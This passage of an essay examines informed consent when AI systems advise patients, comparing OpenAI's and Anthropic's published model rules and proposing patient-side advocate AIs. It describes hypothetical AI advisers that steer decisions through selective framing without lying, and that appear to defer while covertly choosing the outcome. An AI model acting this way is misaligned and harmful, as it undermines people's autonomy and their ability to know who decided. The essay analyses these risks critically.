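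The earlier treatment example shows how persuasion can make consent less informative. The operation suits 60 percent of patients, and each patient judges correctly 90 percent of the time. If a patient agrees to the operation, there is a 93 percent chance that it suits her. Now suppose the adviser can persuade half of those who would have refused, which is close to the share of opponents whom AI persuaded. The chance then falls to 72 percent. If the adviser could persuade everyone to agree, the chance would be 60 percent, the same as if no patient had been asked.

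Consent is supposed to give permission as well as information, and predictability alone does not undermine it. A surgeon may be sure that a man with appendicitis will agree to have his appendix out, because the facts make the choice easy, but the man's consent is still his own. Consent means less when the adviser could as easily have obtained a refusal by selecting different facts. The patient's answer then depends on what the adviser wanted, and her signature does little to show that she made the decision.

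An AI adviser could steer a patient's decision without lying. The law of informed consent mainly guards against missing information, so it would cover an AI that concealed a material risk. It is less suited to an AI that disclosed every risk, but in whatever order, tone and quantity made a particular choice most likely. Courts ask what a reasonable patient would have decided if she had known the risks. If the adviser is persuasive enough, they might also have to ask what she would have decided if someone else had explained them.

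### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Companies that build AI systems already publish rules for how these systems should treat people's choices. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says its models should serve what people value, within limits it sets and subject to human oversight. They should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value.

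Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude has to weigh their welfare against their autonomy, and Anthropic thinks it should generally favour autonomy. The constitution also forbids manipulation, and suggests that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

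The two documents give somewhat different reasons to defer. If instructions matter because they show what a person values, this is the argument from knowledge again, and it weakens when an AI has better evidence, such as from an accurate enough preference predictor. OpenAI's separate commitment to human agency may still give a reason to defer. Anthropic's talk of a right to decide is closer to what Enoch calls sovereignty, which does not depend on who knows best. But Anthropic lets Claude weigh this right against welfare, so a large enough danger could presumably outweigh it. A doctor who respects a competent Jehovah's Witness's refusal of blood does not weigh the patient's right to decide against the patient's welfare.

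The difference may matter less than it seems, because both companies are mostly deciding what their models will help with. An AI that declines to help with a dangerous fast is more like a doctor who won't provide a treatment she thinks harmful, which the law allows, than a doctor who forces a patient to eat. The comparison with forced treatment will become more important as AI systems gain the power to act for people by moving their money or controlling their medical devices.

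### Whether an AI should defer as doctors do

The case for a patient's veto is in some ways stronger against an AI than against a doctor. A veto is most useful when an adviser may have the wrong aims, and nobody can yet be sure what a very capable AI is aiming at. An AI with a mistaken idea of what patients want could also repeat the mistake with millions of people, while a doctor with the same idea affects only his own patients. If patients are free to refuse the AI's advice, an unusual number of refusals might reveal the mistake.

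The reasons based on sovereignty and the body also apply unchanged. A patient who wakes to find that a robot has removed her tumour without asking has the same complaint as if a surgeon had done it, even if the robot knew more than any surgeon.

The strongest argument against deference is that it could become very harmful. When doctors were often wrong, a patient who ignored them might not lose much. If an AI could prevent nearly every early death, each mistaken refusal might shorten someone's life by decades. People who accept Den Hartogh's view, that the right to decide partly depends on what is at stake, would have to take this seriously. Those who accept the threshold view would not think it a reason to override competent adults, but they might want the AI to try harder to change people's minds, which brings back the problem of persuasion.

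An AI can also follow a rule to defer to people without giving them any control, if it steers them to the answer it has chosen and then does what they say. This might even be worse than openly overruling them, since people can object to a decision when they know someone else made it. A duty to defer would therefore also need a duty not to steer, which is harder to enforce because honest explanation changes minds too.

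Some decisions happen too fast or too often for anyone to approve each one. *The Heart of the Matter*, by Burton, Clayville and colleagues, describes Joe, a heart patient with a pacemaker and an implanted defibrillator that can restart his heart. He has asked not to be resuscitated, so his doctor asks whether he wants the defibrillator turned off. Joe can't approve every heartbeat that the pacemaker regulates, but he can decide whether to have the pacemaker and whether to keep it on. Burton and colleagues point out that informed consent is deliberately inefficient, because it puts understanding ahead of speed and lets people withdraw partway. A manufacturer would find it easier to update every implant at once and assume that patients had agreed when they accepted the device, but a patient whose wishes had changed would then lose the chance to say so.

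### An adviser on the patient's side

Patients who can't judge a powerful AI by themselves could use another AI that works for them. It would read the hospital AI's recommendation, look for missing treatments, and point out attempts to steer the patient. Aguirre and colleagues (2020) defend a similar idea in *AI Loyalty*, arguing that designers should minimise an AI's conflicts of interest, disclose any that remain, and put its users' interests first. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) make the related proposal that people, rather than large technology platforms, should control the AI agents that act for them.

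Such an adviser could do much of what a sister who is a nurse does for a patient now, with far more knowledge and time. It could also argue against a sales pitch, so that the patient hears both sides. Rahman's judges did better with two opposed advisers than with one, and a patient who can't spot a false claim herself may recognise it once her own AI shows her the evidence.

But she would need to know that this second adviser was loyal, and if she can't judge the hospital's AI, she may not be able to judge her own either. An independent body could test personal advisers before anyone relied on them, as regulators test drugs. The testers would face the widening gap that Engels and colleagues describe, but they could set traps and examine thousands of cases, which no patient could do.

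The two advisers would also need to make different mistakes. If each misses a serious danger one time in ten and their errors are independent, both will miss it one time in a hundred. If they are copies of the same model, both may miss it one time in ten, and the patient will be reassured by their agreement without being any safer. Buying the second AI from another company would reduce this problem but might not remove it, because different companies may train their models on much the same data.

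Unequal access is another problem. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could give more power to whoever can afford the best systems, or to the companies that supply those systems and decide what they argue for. A patient with a cheap adviser would be at a disadvantage against a hospital or insurer with an expensive one. Limiting the length and speed of the stronger AI's messages might narrow the gap, since such limits removed AI's advantage over the debaters.

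Even an excellent personal adviser would leave one decision with the patient. It could tell her that the hospital's ranking puts survival ahead of time at home, and that she has usually cared more about being at home. If she then told it to choose for her, she would be delegating, as many patients do with doctors they trust. She could take the decision back as long as the adviser reminded her that she could and did not try to dissuade her.
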